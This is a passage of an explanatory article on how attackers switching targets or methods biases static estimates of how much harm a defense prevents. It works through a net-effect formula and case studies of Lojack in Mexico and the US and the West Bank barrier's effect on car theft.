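# How attacker substitution biases static estimates of defensive risk reduction

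## Why a defense can succeed where it stands and prevent less harm overall

People deciding whether to pay for a defense often estimate how much harm it will prevent by comparing the harm with and without it, assuming that attackers will keep choosing the same targets and methods. This is called a static estimate. It can be wrong because attackers may respond to the defense by switching to another target, method, place, time or tool, which is known as substitution. Some of the harm that the defense prevented then happens elsewhere. The problem arises in counterterrorism, policing, computer security and efforts to prevent the misuse of AI models.

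Suppose burglars try a bakery's door ten times a year, get in five times and take $2,000 each time, so the baker loses $10,000 a year. The baker then fits a better lock, and only one try in ten succeeds. On a static estimate, the lock cuts the yearly loss to $2,000 and prevents $8,000 of harm. That figure may be exactly right for the baker. But if the four burglaries the lock prevents happen at the florist's next door instead, at $2,000 each, the two shops together lose as much as before, even though the lock works and the baker is $8,000 better off.

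### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The baker's sum is a small version of the estimate that security agencies make. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, set out its parts in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period, for instance the annual chance of a radiological attack on a city's football stadium. Vulnerability is the probability that damage follows, given such an attack. Consequence is the expected size of the damage, given an attack that does some. Multiplying them gives the damage to expect over the period:

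Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Burglaries happen often, so the baker's calculation uses the expected number of attempts instead of the probability of one, multiplying ten attempts by one half and then by $2,000. Deaths, injuries and lost property each need a separate calculation, since an attack may be likely to cause one kind of damage and unlikely to cause another.

The product is appealing partly because each factor matches a kind of defense. In RAND's scheme, intelligence work and operations against terrorist groups lower the threat, surveillance and stronger buildings lower vulnerability, and emergency preparation lowers the consequence. An analyst can therefore make a static estimate of a defense's value by changing the factor it affects, holding the other two fixed, and subtracting the new product from the old one. Willis and colleagues instead left the relation between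 security spending and risk reduction for further study, and they noted that terrorists might respond to new protection in New York City by turning to less protected areas.

Larger analyses break the factors down further. The US Department of Homeland Security's glossary for its risk analysts (DHS, 2010) describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a method that considers possible combinations of events and gives each a probability. In one of its examples, an attack succeeds only if the guards fail to stop it (probability 0.1) and the security equipment also fails (probability 0.3). Multiplying the two gives 0.03, which is correct only if the failures are independent. DHS also warns that when an event depends on human will, its probability may depend on what the event would achieve.

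### Why the method suits floods better than burglars

Suppose a town raises its levee. To estimate the new risk, an engineer lowers the probability that the levee fails in a flood of a given size, keeps the old figures for how often such floods come and what they destroy, and multiplies again. This is reasonable because the height of the levee does not affect the rain upstream. Some water may spill over the opposite bank instead, but the engineer can calculate that beforehand from physical rules. Equipment is similar. A better valve in one pump does not usually make the next pump more likely to break. DHS calls such risks non-adaptive because their causes do not change in reaction to protective measures. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) adds that analysts of natural hazards usually have long records to work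 from and decades of experience in checking their models.

Burglars and terrorists choose where to strike partly by looking at vulnerability and consequence. The ten attempts on the bakery were partly due to its bad lock, so an analyst who assumes a better lock but still counts ten attempts changes a cause while holding its effect fixed. The National Research Council notes that an intelligent adversary looks for places where vulnerability and consequences are high, so the probability of each threat shifts as defenders harden targets. Risk still depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but an analyst must estimate how they vary together instead of simply multiplying them. The Council thought the three factors were a suitable way to organize information, while risk analysts disagreed over whether probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) could handle attackers who choose their targets.

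The same problem affects the "before" figure. To value a countermeasure, analysts often first estimate the risk with no countermeasures. DHS considers this reasonable for natural hazards but not for crime and terrorism, because the analyst removes the defense without considering how attackers would respond. If the baker removed the new lock, more or fewer burglars might come than before it was installed, depending on what they had turned to in the meantime.

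The National Research Council observes that an analysis tends to overstate what a defense achieves if it ignores switching by attackers, and to understate it if it ignores deterrence. Some burglars who see the new lock will give up burglary, or at least give up that street, and a calculation that still counts ten attempts doesn't account for them.

*Danger Zone*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, reviewed more than 60 articles and reports and found that the literature on terrorism risk still centers on the three-factor definition (threat, vulnerability and consequence). It also contrasts ordinary PRA, which leaves out the defender's actions, with statistical decision theory, which defines risk as the average loss from taking a given action. Under the decision-theory definition, the risk at the bakery is undefined until we specify what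 the baker will do.

### What attackers do when they meet a defense

Correcting an estimate for attacker adaptation requires specifying how attackers adapt. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018), which draws on the record of al-Qa'ida and associated groups, distinguishes several responses. Attackers can substitute one target or tactic for another. They can hide from the defense, or avoid it without changing target or location. They can also attack the defense itself, or absorb its effects and carry on. The study also allows for other changes in how a group organizes itself.

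All of these have counterparts at the bakery, especially if the baker has hung a camera above the new lock. One burglar substitutes by robbing the florist. Another hides by dressing as a delivery driver, so that nobody watching the camera notices him. A third avoids the lock by coming in through the skylight. A fourth smashes the camera and drills out the lock. A fifth absorbs by continuing to try the same door in the same way, failing nine times in ten. A static estimate correctly describes only the fifth burglar.

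The most useful distinction for correcting an estimate is between two kinds of adaptation, evasion and substitution. In evasion, attackers learn to beat the same defense, as the burglars with the uniform and the drill have done. The defended point becomes more vulnerable again, and its owner can see this because the losses return. Substitution moves the harm somewhere the owner may have no reason to look, while the defended point still looks as safe as estimated. The two also call for different remedies, because a better lock may stop a burglar who drills but doesn't help the florist.

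The skylight is a borderline case because whether it counts as substitution depends on what the analyst was estimating. If the estimate covered only burglaries through the bakery's door, the burglar on the roof has substituted another route, even though the same baker bears the loss. If it covered all burglaries of the bakery, the analyst should have included the skylight in the calculation and should not have credited the door lock with an 80 percent reduction. Much confusion about how far attackers adapt arises because analysts don't state which of these they are estimating.

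Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), an earlier RAND study by Brian Jackson and other colleagues, sorts the ways terrorist groups overcome defensive technology into four strategies: changing operational practices, changing technology, avoiding the defense and attacking it. There, "avoiding" means moving operations to a different area, which is substitution, while "avoid" in the 2018 classification means getting around the defense while keeping the same target and location. The term "threat shifting" covers adversaries who avoid a safeguard as well as those who overcome it, both in the DHS glossary and in the cybersecurity definition in *Threat Shifting*, an entry from the US standards institute NIST. A figure for threat shifting may therefore mix evasion with substitution.

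Attackers usually give something up when they respond to a defense. Jackson and colleagues count these opportunity costs among the ways each response affects risk, since a group that uses money and people to get past a barrier cannot use them for another attack. According to DHS, a shift may delay the attackers, require extra resources or a more complicated plan, expose them to more surveillance, or lead them to a less damaging target. A defense can have some value for these reasons even when every attacker it blocks eventually tries something else. DHS also notes that a shift can instead lead to an attack that is more likely to succeed or does more damage. If the shop next to the bakery were a jeweler instead of a florist, the baker's lock could leave the two shops worse off than having no lock.

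### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Criminologists call substitution displacement when they look for it in crime data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, lists five forms:

- Place: burglars work the next street.
- Time: they wait until the baker is on holiday.
- Target: they pick the florist.
- Tactic: they talk their way in as meter readers.
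- Offense: they leave burglary for check fraud.

One decision can involve several forms, as when a burglar moves to another street and breaks into a different kind of shop there.

Whether to expect displacement depends on what determines the amount of crime. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, trace the belief that displacement is inevitable to theories in which offenders' motivation fixes the volume of crime and circumstances affect only its pattern. On that view, every burglary that the lock prevents is replaced by another crime. Routine activity theory instead makes the amount of crime depend on suitable targets and capable guardians as much as on willing offenders, so fewer easy targets should mean fewer crimes. Clarke and Weisburd place the rational choice perspective between these two views, since it holds that blocked offenders move on if another crime offers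 roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing regards displacement as the exception rather than the rule. Its likelihood depends, according to the Center, on factors an analyst can check: how motivated the offenders are, which other places and methods they already know, and what opportunities lie nearby. Someone stealing to pay for an addiction is likely to look for another source of money. A casual shoplifter who finds new security at the local market is unlikely to travel to a distant one. A professional burglar may well move on, but has to spend time scouting new streets or learning new methods, and commits fewer burglaries in the meantime.

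A defense can also reduce harm at places it does not protect. Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits, described it as the reverse of displacement, and defined it as the spread of a measure's good effects beyond the places, people, crimes or periods it targeted. It can happen through deterrence, when offenders overestimate how far the risk of arrest extends. If a bus company puts cameras on a few of its buses, vandals who do not know which buses have them may behave on all of them. It can also happen through discouragement, when the reward no longer seems worth the effort, even though the risk of arrest is the same. Clarke and Weisburd give the example of a housing estate where burglars broke into homes to steal cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Once some homes have billed meters, burglars can no longer count on finding cash in any given home, so the homes that still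 have coin meters become safer too.

The baker's new lock might also protect the florist next door. Burglars who notice it may assume that the whole row has new locks, or decide that the street is too much trouble. A static estimate of the lock's effect on the bakery would miss this benefit, just as it misses the harm to the florist when burglars go next door instead. Both effects can happen at once, with some burglars moving to the florist's and others leaving the street.

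### Whether the asset is safer and whether the world is safer

The baker wants to know whether the bakery is safer, while the police want to know whether there is less burglary on the whole street. If burglars move from the bakery to the florist, an estimate that leaves out the florist's losses can be right about the bakery and wrong about the street, and the error won't show in the calculation. DHS describes this situation under "risk transfer", where better security at one facility may make another a more attractive target. Brian Jackson and colleagues drew the same distinction in their 2007 RAND study. When a terrorist group moves its operations away from a defensive technology, the technology may count as successful protection for the area where it stands, even though it has limited influence on the overall level of terrorism.

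Whether a defense should be judged by harm at its own site or by harm overall can depend on who is deciding. An embassy's security officer has a duty to the people in the embassy and can reasonably buy a barrier that sends attackers elsewhere. A government that pays for barriers at every embassy from one budget has to count the attacks that move to other embassies or to hotels. Sometimes moving the attack is the purpose of the defense. If a barrier diverts attackers from a chemical plant in a crowded district to an empty warehouse, society gains a good deal even if the number of attacks stays the same.

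The local effect of a defense is the fraction by which harm through the defended route falls. The net effect is the change in harm over all routes, as a fraction of the original harm through the defended route. In the opening example, the lock has a local effect of 80 percent, but its net effect is zero because the florist loses everything the baker saves. The distinction also applies to an AI developer that blocks harmful requests to its model. The developer can learn how its model responds by counting refusals, but whether the people who made those requests end up with less help in causing harm depends also on what they can get from other models, the internet and each other.

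## Calculating the net effect

To estimate the overall change in harm from a static estimate, an analyst needs three more numbers: the share of prevented attempts that reappear elsewhere, the harm they do there, and the reduction in harm at places the defense does not cover. The calculation is simple, but the numbers are hard to find. Two studies of the same car-tracking device, one in Mexico and one in the United States, reached very different results.

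### The formula

H is the yearly harm through the defended route before the defense exists, and L is the defense's local effect. The static estimate of the harm prevented each year is L × H. For the bakery, H is $10,000 and L is 0.8, so the estimate is $8,000.

The substitution rate, s, is the share of prevented attempts that reappear elsewhere. On average, each of these does r times as much harm as the attempt it replaces, where r is the relative harm, so the harm that comes back is L × H × s × r. In the florist's case, s and r both equal 1, so the whole $8,000 comes back.

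Diffusion of benefits has the opposite effect. Suppose the lock also deters burglars from the shoe shop across the road, whose losses fall by $1,600 a year. The diffusion term, d, is that fall as a share of the local reduction, so here it is 1,600 ÷ 8,000, or 0.2. In general, diffusion prevents further losses of L × H × d.

Subtracting the harm that comes back, adding the diffused benefit and dividing by H gives the net effect:

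N = L(1 − s·r + d)

Overall harm falls if N is positive and rises if N is negative. Because H has dropped out, an analyst can use the formula without knowing the original harm in dollars or deaths.

The defended route may account for only a small share of total harm. If that share is w, total harm falls by w·N.

### When the correction matters

Suppose a hypothetical defense removes 90 percent of the harm on its route. Half the prevented attempts reappear elsewhere, each doing 80 percent as much harm as before, and no benefit diffuses to other routes. The net reduction is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 54 percent of the route's original harm. If the attempts that reappear are instead 2.5 times as harmful as the ones they replace, the net reduction is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 2.5), or −22.5 percent, which means the defense increases harm. If the route carries 30 percent of all harm, total harm falls by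 about 16 percent in the first case and rises by about 7 percent in the second.

The terms in the bracket show that the local effect overstates the net effect when s·r is greater than d, and understates it when s·r is less than d. The defense increases harm overall when s·r is greater than 1 + d. The table applies this to a defense with a local effect of 90 percent.

| s | r | d | Net effect | Result |
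|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 54% | Static estimate too high |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 90% | Static estimate right, because the errors cancel |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 108% | Static estimate too low |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0% | No overall change |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −22.5% | Harm rises |

A net effect above 100 percent looks odd but is possible, since the defense can prevent harm on routes other than its own.

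L affects the size of the net effect but not its sign. If s·r is greater than 1 + d, a stronger version of the same defense does more damage than a weak one, provided the other numbers stay the same. It also follows that, without diffusion, a defense can increase harm only if the attempts that reappear are worse than the ones they replace, because s cannot exceed 1. When half the attempts reappear, they must be more than twice as harmful. When a tenth do, they must be more than ten times as harmful. This is a useful check on anyone who says that a defense will backfire. (If a burglar makes up for one lost bakery by robbing three kiosks, the analyst should count the three as one replacement and put their combined loss into r.)

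Criminologists distinguish displacement by whether r is above or below 1. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, Guerette (2009) calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old, as when robbers turn to petty theft or a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one. It is malign when the new crime is more serious or falls on more vulnerable people. Guerette also counts displacement as benign when the same volume of crime is spread over more victims instead of hitting a few people repeatedly. Measured in dollars, the harm in that case is unchanged and r is 1, so the analyst has to decide what counts as harm before choosing r.

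In Guerette's example, a police project leads to 100 fewer crimes in the target area and 50 more in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which produces the guide, recommends a similar calculation, the total net effect, which adjusts the target area's result for displacement and diffusion and compares it with changes in a control area. Unless analysts weight crimes by harm, they are counting every crime as equally harmful. The calculation also combines displacement and diffusion, because one burglar arriving in an area and another leaving it cancel out in the crime figures. This doesn't affect N, which depends only on the difference between d and s·r, but an analyst cannot take s directly from such figures and apply it to another defense.

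The formula describes a single period, and s may change as attackers learn.

### A tracking device in Mexico

Lojack is a small radio device hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the company switches the device on remotely, and trackers follow its signal to the car. Under an exclusive agreement with Lojack's distributor in Mexico, Ford put the device into new cars of certain models, at no charge to the buyer, in four states that contain the country's two largest metropolitan areas. The program began with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and covered nine models by 2003. Ford's dealers advertised which models had the device, so thieves knew which cars to avoid even though they could not see it.

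Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured the effect on thefts of these cars and of others. Gonzalez-Navarro matched sales figures to insurers' reports of individual thefts from January 1999 to December 2004, which recorded the model, year of sale and state. The study used an interrupted time series, which compares each group of cars with its own past, because thefts displaced into states without the device would have contaminated a comparison between those states and the states that had it. The method attributes to the program any shift in thefts that coincides with the program's arrival, after allowing for the number and age of the cars, differences between models and states, and each state's own trend.

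This works only if nothing else changed thefts of those cars at the same time. In support, Gonzalez-Navarro found that before the program, thefts of the models later included in it followed much the same trend as thefts of other models. Ford executives also said they aimed to sell more cars, so they had no obvious reason to pick models whose theft rates were about to fall.

These are the study's estimates for the four groups of cars. The standard error indicates how far an estimate might be off by chance, and an estimated change of less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

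| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected models, program states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Same models, other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models, program states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by 52 percent, but from a much lower base, so the increase was only 22 a year. Dividing 22 by 119 gives a displaced share of about 18 percent. If every theft is equally harmful and the other two groups did not change, the net effect is 0.48 × (1 − 0.18), or about 39 percent. This matches the net drop of 97 thefts a year, which is 39 percent of the original 247. Raising or lowering the 22 by two standard errors gives a net effect between about 35 and 43 percent.

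The protected group accounted for only 247 of the 4,986 yearly thefts across the four groups, so w is about 5 percent, and the program reduced the total by only about 2 percent.

The geography supports displacement as the explanation. Thefts of the same models rose by 156 percent in the nearest third of the other states, whose capitals lie within about 320 kilometers of a program state's capital. Farther away, the estimated increases were smaller, and Gonzalez-Navarro could not distinguish them from zero. Thieves seem to have kept supplying the same buyers by stealing cars in nearby states. The concentration on the same models fits a market in stolen parts, because a garage repairing a Windstar cannot use a door from a Nissan.

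Whether thieves also turned to other models is much less certain. The study found no clear sign that they did, and in an online appendix Gonzalez-Navarro reported that thefts of models in the same categories as the protected ones, such as minivans and sedans, did not increase in the program states either. But these groups are so large that displacement could go undetected. If all 97 of the thefts that seem to have disappeared had moved to other models in the program states, thefts of those models would have risen by 2.5 percent, far too little for this data to detect. The study could also have missed a large diffusion of benefits, since its central estimate for those models is a fall of 298 thefts.

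An earlier analysis of the same program found a much smaller net effect. In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) used records up to August 2005 and a different statistical model, and estimated that thefts of protected cars fell by 55 percent, or 152 a year. In states bordering the program states, thefts rose by an estimated 21 a year for the same models and about 80 for other models, with further increases in the next ring of states. The statistically significant changes summed to around zero. Displacement was therefore almost complete in the 2008 version but 18 percent in the 2013 version, mainly because the later version found no reliable increase among other models. The increase of about 20 thefts a year among protected models in bordering states is the most trustworthy figure because it appears in both versions.

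Car thieves might also have taken up other crimes, but the data on this are weak. The 2013 study had only yearly conviction rates by state, with 27 or 28 observations for each type of crime. Convictions for kidnapping and drug offenses did not change detectably. Theft convictions rose by about 10 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. If it was real, the device may have helped the police catch car thieves, or car thieves may have started stealing other things.

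### The same device in the United States

In the US, anyone could buy Lojack, and no sticker showed which cars had it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after Lojack arrived, and fell less in the rest of the state. Other crimes did not change appreciably. According to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides, the study covered 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, and only about 2 percent of cars had the device five years after it entered a market.

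The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that after Lojack was introduced, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Crime was changing quickly in those years for other reasons, so Lojack may not have caused all of these declines. The summary's more direct estimate of Lojack's effect is that every three devices in central cities prevented one theft a year.

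Ayres and Levitt estimated that Lojack owners and their insurers together received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. A car with Lojack was as likely as any other to attract a thief, but the police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had it, against roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. If the gain to owners and insurers counts as the local reduction, everyone else's gain was more than nine times as large, so d exceeded s·r by more than 9. A static estimate based on the cars that had Lojack would have missed more than 90 percent of the benefit.

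The two countries differed in more than what thieves could see. In Mexico, Ford fitted the device to every new car of a few models, while American buyers fitted it to a small fraction of all cars, and the researchers used different methods. But the Mexican program also allows a comparison within one country. After the first year, owners had to pay around $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60 percent did. Thieves could not tell from the outside who had paid. Gonzalez-Navarro found that the device cut thefts by 51 percent in a car's first year and 44 percent in its second. Owners who stopped paying seem to have kept most of their protection because others went on paying, although thieves may simply not have known that the service could lapse.

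### Why visibility changes the sign

The 2008 paper explains the difference with a simple model of a thief's decision. Let B be what a buyer pays for the car, P the chance that the police or the tracking company catches up with the thief before delivery, J the cost to the thief of going to jail, and C the time and equipment that the theft takes. The thief steals the car if

B(1 − P) − J·P ≥ C

When thieves know which cars have Lojack, P rises for those cars and stays the same for the rest. Thieves then switch to unprotected cars, and because buyers still want parts, the price of cars that can supply them may rise. Owners of unprotected cars can therefore end up worse off. When thieves can't tell which cars have Lojack, they have to treat every similar car as if it carried the average risk, so P rises for all of them.

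With Lojack in 2 percent of cars, the average risk to someone stealing a single car barely changes. The risk is much greater for a chop shop, a garage that takes stolen cars apart to sell the pieces, because one tracked car can lead the police to the whole business. If 3 percent of cars have the device and a shop handles 50 stolen cars a year, the chance that none of them has it is 0.97^50, or 22 percent. The shop therefore has a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one tracked car, according to the University of Notre Dame slides. At 100 cars a year, the chance is 95 percent. According to NBER, Lojack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

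A steering-wheel lock has the opposite effect. Schneier (2005), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*, quotes an article in which the Yale professors Barry Nalebuff and Ian Ayres compare Lojack with the Club, a visible bar that locks across the wheel. They argue that the Club helps protect the car it is on, but only by shifting the risk to the next one. A thief can pick a parked car without the bar with almost no extra effort.

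The sign of the net effect depends on whether attackers can tell defended targets from undefended ones before they choose. Hiding the defense is not enough, since the device was just as well hidden in a Mexican Ford as in an American car. Publicity can help or hurt, depending on what it reveals. Clarke and Weisburd describe a bus operator in the north of England that put working cameras on two of its 80 buses and dummies on three. Vandalism fell sharply across the fleet. Staff had taken one of the camera buses around local schools, so children knew that cameras existed but not how few there were. In New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20 percent after Caller-ID became available, when only 1 or 2 percent of customers had it.

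A similar thing happened in a group of university parking lots described by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in the year after the university installed a camera, and they fell just as much in the one lot that the camera did not cover. These before-and-after figures cannot rule out that crime was falling anyway, but they agree with the American Lojack results. In both cases offenders knew about the defense but not which targets it covered, whereas Mexican thieves learned from Ford's advertising which cars had Lojack.

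People prefer to buy protection that benefits them personally. Clarke and Weisburd note that owners of hidden trackers want to advertise them on the car, which protects the owner a little more but also helps thieves find cars without one. They suggest that distributing such devices for free might sometimes make sense as public policy. Ayres and Levitt concluded that the market would supply too little Lojack because buyers receive so little of the benefit.

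### Common errors

A common error is to count attempts when the question is about harm. The Mexican insurers recorded a theft even if the police later found the car, so the 48 percent fall in thefts doesn't measure the change in cars lost for good. The general recovery rate in Mexico was 48 percent, while Gonzalez-Navarro cites a rate of 95 percent for cars with Lojack. If those rates applied here, owners of the protected models would have lost about 128 cars for good each year before the program and about 6 afterwards. The 22 displaced thefts would have added about 11 permanent losses elsewhere. The net fall in permanent losses would then be more than 85 percent, compared with 39 percent for thefts.

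That calculation overstates the device's benefit, since many owners let the service lapse. It also leaves out violence, although more than half of car thefts in Mexico happen at gunpoint and recovering the car does not undo a driver's injuries. The 39 percent is the right figure for someone concerned with armed robbery, while something closer to the higher figure suits an insurer concerned with missing cars.

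An analyst who learns that half the attackers move on can easily forget r and just halve the benefit. For the invented defense with a local effect of 90 percent, this gives a net effect of 45 percent whatever the attackers do next. The correct result was a 54 percent reduction in harm in one case and a 22.5 percent increase in the other.

The mistake is less obvious when the most harmful attackers are also the most likely to move. Suppose the baker's lock prevents four burglaries, two by amateurs who would have taken $1,000 each time and two by professionals who would have taken $3,000 each time. The amateurs give up, and the professionals take the same amount from the florist instead, so $6,000 of the $8,000 in prevented harm comes back. Each moved burglary does as much harm as the one it replaces, so if s is the share of burglaries that move, the formula gives only $4,000. Calculating s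 as a share of the prevented harm corrects this by making it 0.75.

Analysts can also go wrong by applying s to attempts that the defense blocked without making the attacker give up on the target. If burglars keep trying the bakery door ten times a year, fail nine times, and never try the florist next door, the lock has prevented four burglaries without displacing any. So s is zero, and the net effect equals the local effect of 80 percent. If an analyst had read that half of burglars who give up on a target go elsewhere, and applied that figure to the four prevented burglaries, they would wrongly halve the lock's estimated effect.

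The same mistake is possible with the Mexican figures. At the recovery rates above, the program prevented about 122 permanent losses a year among protected cars. Roughly half were prevented because thieves left the cars alone, and the rest because trackers located cars already stolen. The 18 percent displaced share covers only the thefts that thieves gave up on, so applying it to all 122 losses would give about 22 displaced losses, twice the right number. In the formula, s is the share of prevented harm that comes from abandoned attempts multiplied by the share of those attempts that reappear, or about 9 percent here. If the bakery burglar keeps trying the door until he gets in, he has not substituted, so what he takes counts in L.

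## Checking whether the measured effect is already inflated

The formula for the net effect starts from a measurement of the local effect, L. Harm at a defended target may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the defense, so analysts usually find similar targets without the defense, measure how harm changed in both groups, and subtract one change from the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the defense has no effect on the comparison group. If attackers switch from defended targets to targets in the comparison group, the method counts each displaced attack twice, once as a fall in the defended group and once as a rise in the comparison group.

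Suppose two similar streets each have 100 burglaries a year. The shops on one street fit new locks, and burglaries there fall by 40, to 60. Twenty of those 40 burglaries happen on the other street instead, raising its total to 120, so burglaries across both streets fall by only 20. An analyst who measures the effect by comparing the two streets reports a reduction of 60, because the street with new locks now has 60 fewer burglaries than the other.

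If the two groups are the same size and all the displaced harm lands in the comparison group, the measured effect is

L(1 + s·r − d)

The signs of s·r and d are the reverse of those in the formula for the net effect, so substitution raises the measured effect above L by exactly as much as it lowers the net effect below L. A defense that moved every attack next door would have a net effect of zero and a measured effect of twice L. A larger comparison group reduces the distortion, since 20 extra burglaries barely change the average over fifty streets, but those burglaries still reduce the net effect.

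Assigning the defense at random makes the groups alike beforehand, but it doesn't stop one group from affecting the other afterwards. Experiments in online marketplaces have the same problem because buyers and sellers in one group compete with those in the other. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites an email marketing experiment on eBay in which ignoring this competition exaggerated the effect about twofold. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) found that, in pricing experiments on Airbnb, such interference could account for at least 32.6 percent of an estimated effect.

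### Car theft and the West Bank barrier

Israel began building a barrier along the West Bank in June 2002, mainly to stop suicide bombers. It also obstructed car thieves. About 80 percent of the cars stolen in Israel went to the West Bank, where chop shops sold many of the parts back to Israeli garages. Before the barrier, gangs drove most of these cars across on uncontrolled, unpaved routes. Afterwards they had to use main roads and pass through checkpoints.

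Israel built the northern section of its West Bank barrier first because most of the bombers had come from the northern West Bank. Legal appeals over the route helped delay the southern section until after 2005. Car theft did not affect which section came first, so Getmansky, Grossman and Wright (2019) could study the barrier's effect on car theft in *Border Walls and Smuggling Spillovers*. They used police records of the cars stolen each month in each Israeli locality from October 2000 to January 2004. They divided the localities into three zones: the north, which had the barrier; the south, which did not have it yet; and distant localities, which were too far from the West Bank for the barrier to matter because thieves there took cars to the Galilee, Lebanon or Egypt.

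These are the average monthly thefts per 1,000 residents:

| Zone | Before June 2002 | From June 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (protected) | 1.02 | 0.56 | −0.46 |
| South (not yet protected) | 0.87 | 1.07 | +0.20 |
| Distant localities | 0.34 | 0.29 | −0.05 |

Getmansky and colleagues first compared the protected north with the unprotected south. After adjusting for population, distance from the border and other differences, they estimated that the barrier reduced thefts by 0.671 per 1,000 residents a month, about two-thirds of the north's original rate. They then compared each zone with the distant localities and found that thefts fell by 0.415 in the north and rose by 0.256 in the south. These changes add up to 0.671, so the increase in the south accounted for more than a third of the apparent benefit.

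The timing is consistent with the barrier being the cause. One month into construction, thefts in the north fell to roughly half their earlier average, while thefts in the south began to rise steadily. Police numbers grew at similar rates in both zones, so a shift of officers to the north probably doesn't explain the change. Thefts also fell more in northern towns where the barrier lengthened thieves' route, by about 6 percent for each extra kilometer.

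### How much of the theft moved south

Dividing 0.256 by 0.415 gives a displaced share of 62 percent. Yet Getmansky and colleagues conclude that the increase in the south offset the north's reduction "almost entirely". They cite the average across all localities, which fell only from 0.73 to 0.67.

The northern and southern zones had similar populations, so the number of people exposed explains little of the difference. The Getmansky and colleagues appendix shows 288 northern localities averaging about 2,900 residents and 321 southern ones averaging about 2,700. Population matters because the estimates are rates per 1,000 residents. If the south had 62 percent more residents than the north, its smaller increase would cancel the whole reduction. Adjusting for population raises the displaced share from 62 to 64 percent, and giving every locality equal weight raises it to 69 percent.

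The overall average is a poor measure here because about a third of its localities are distant. Even with no displacement, the north's fall would have lowered the average by only about 0.13. The average actually fell by 0.06, which suggests that the south offset a little over half of the reduction.

A complete offset is still possible. The method assumes that without the barrier, thefts would have changed by the same number per 1,000 residents in every zone. If they would have changed by the same percentage, the 15 percent fall in the distant localities implies that the barrier prevented 0.31 thefts in the north and added 0.33 in the south. The fall in the distant localities was small enough to be due to chance, so neither assumption is clearly right. The displaced share also depends on the data used. It is 97 percent when the data cover only the ten months before and after construction began.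 Leaving the crowded localities between the north and south out of the distant group lowers it to 48 percent. An analyst using this study's displaced share should use a range from about half to nearly all.

### Different thieves

From early 2003, police in the south caught more thieves from the south, but arrest records show no increase in the number they caught from the north. That number should have risen too if northern gangs had moved their business south. Getmansky and colleagues think northern gangs stayed away because rivals were likely to retaliate violently. Southern gangs presumably stole more to meet a demand for parts that northern gangs could no longer supply.

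The northern gangs probably turned to burglary, since they could sell what they took from homes without crossing into the West Bank. In the south and in the distant localities, break-ins tended to fall more where car theft fell more. This link was much weaker in the north, as it would be if some car thieves had become burglars. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from differences between towns and nobody traced individual thieves from one crime to the other.

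The substitution rate, s, should count these attempts regardless of who makes them. An analyst who tracked only the northern gangs would have found no displacement of car theft, even though the barrier increased car theft in the south. Counting only car theft would miss any extra burglaries, so 62 percent may be too low for crime as a whole.

### When the comparison group benefits

Diffusion of benefits causes the opposite error from displacement, making a defense look less effective than it is. If the new locks on the first street had also put burglars off the second, so that burglaries there fell from 100 to 80, the two streets together would have had 60 fewer burglaries, but the gap between them would have been only 20. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) explains that the method subtracts any spillover onto the comparison group from the estimated effect.

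A similar error may explain a disagreement about Empowerment Zones, an American program that gives businesses incentives to locate in poor neighborhoods. One study compared the zones with neighborhoods whose applications to the program had been rejected, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Another compared the zones with neighborhoods within 1,000 feet of them and found no significant effect. Butts points out that both results make sense if the program also helped the neighborhoods just outside the zones. Similarly, someone who compared the English buses that had cameras with the rest of the fleet might have concluded that the cameras had no effect, because vandalism decreased on all the buses.

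### Using a comparison group out of attackers' reach

The best remedy is usually a comparison group that displaced attackers cannot easily reach, as in the barrier study. Police guards in Buenos Aires show how much this choice can matter. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community center there in July 1994 and killed 85 people, the government put police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. The original analysis covered 876 city blocks in three neighborhoods, 37 of them guarded, and found that the guards reduced car theft on their own blocks by about 75 percent.

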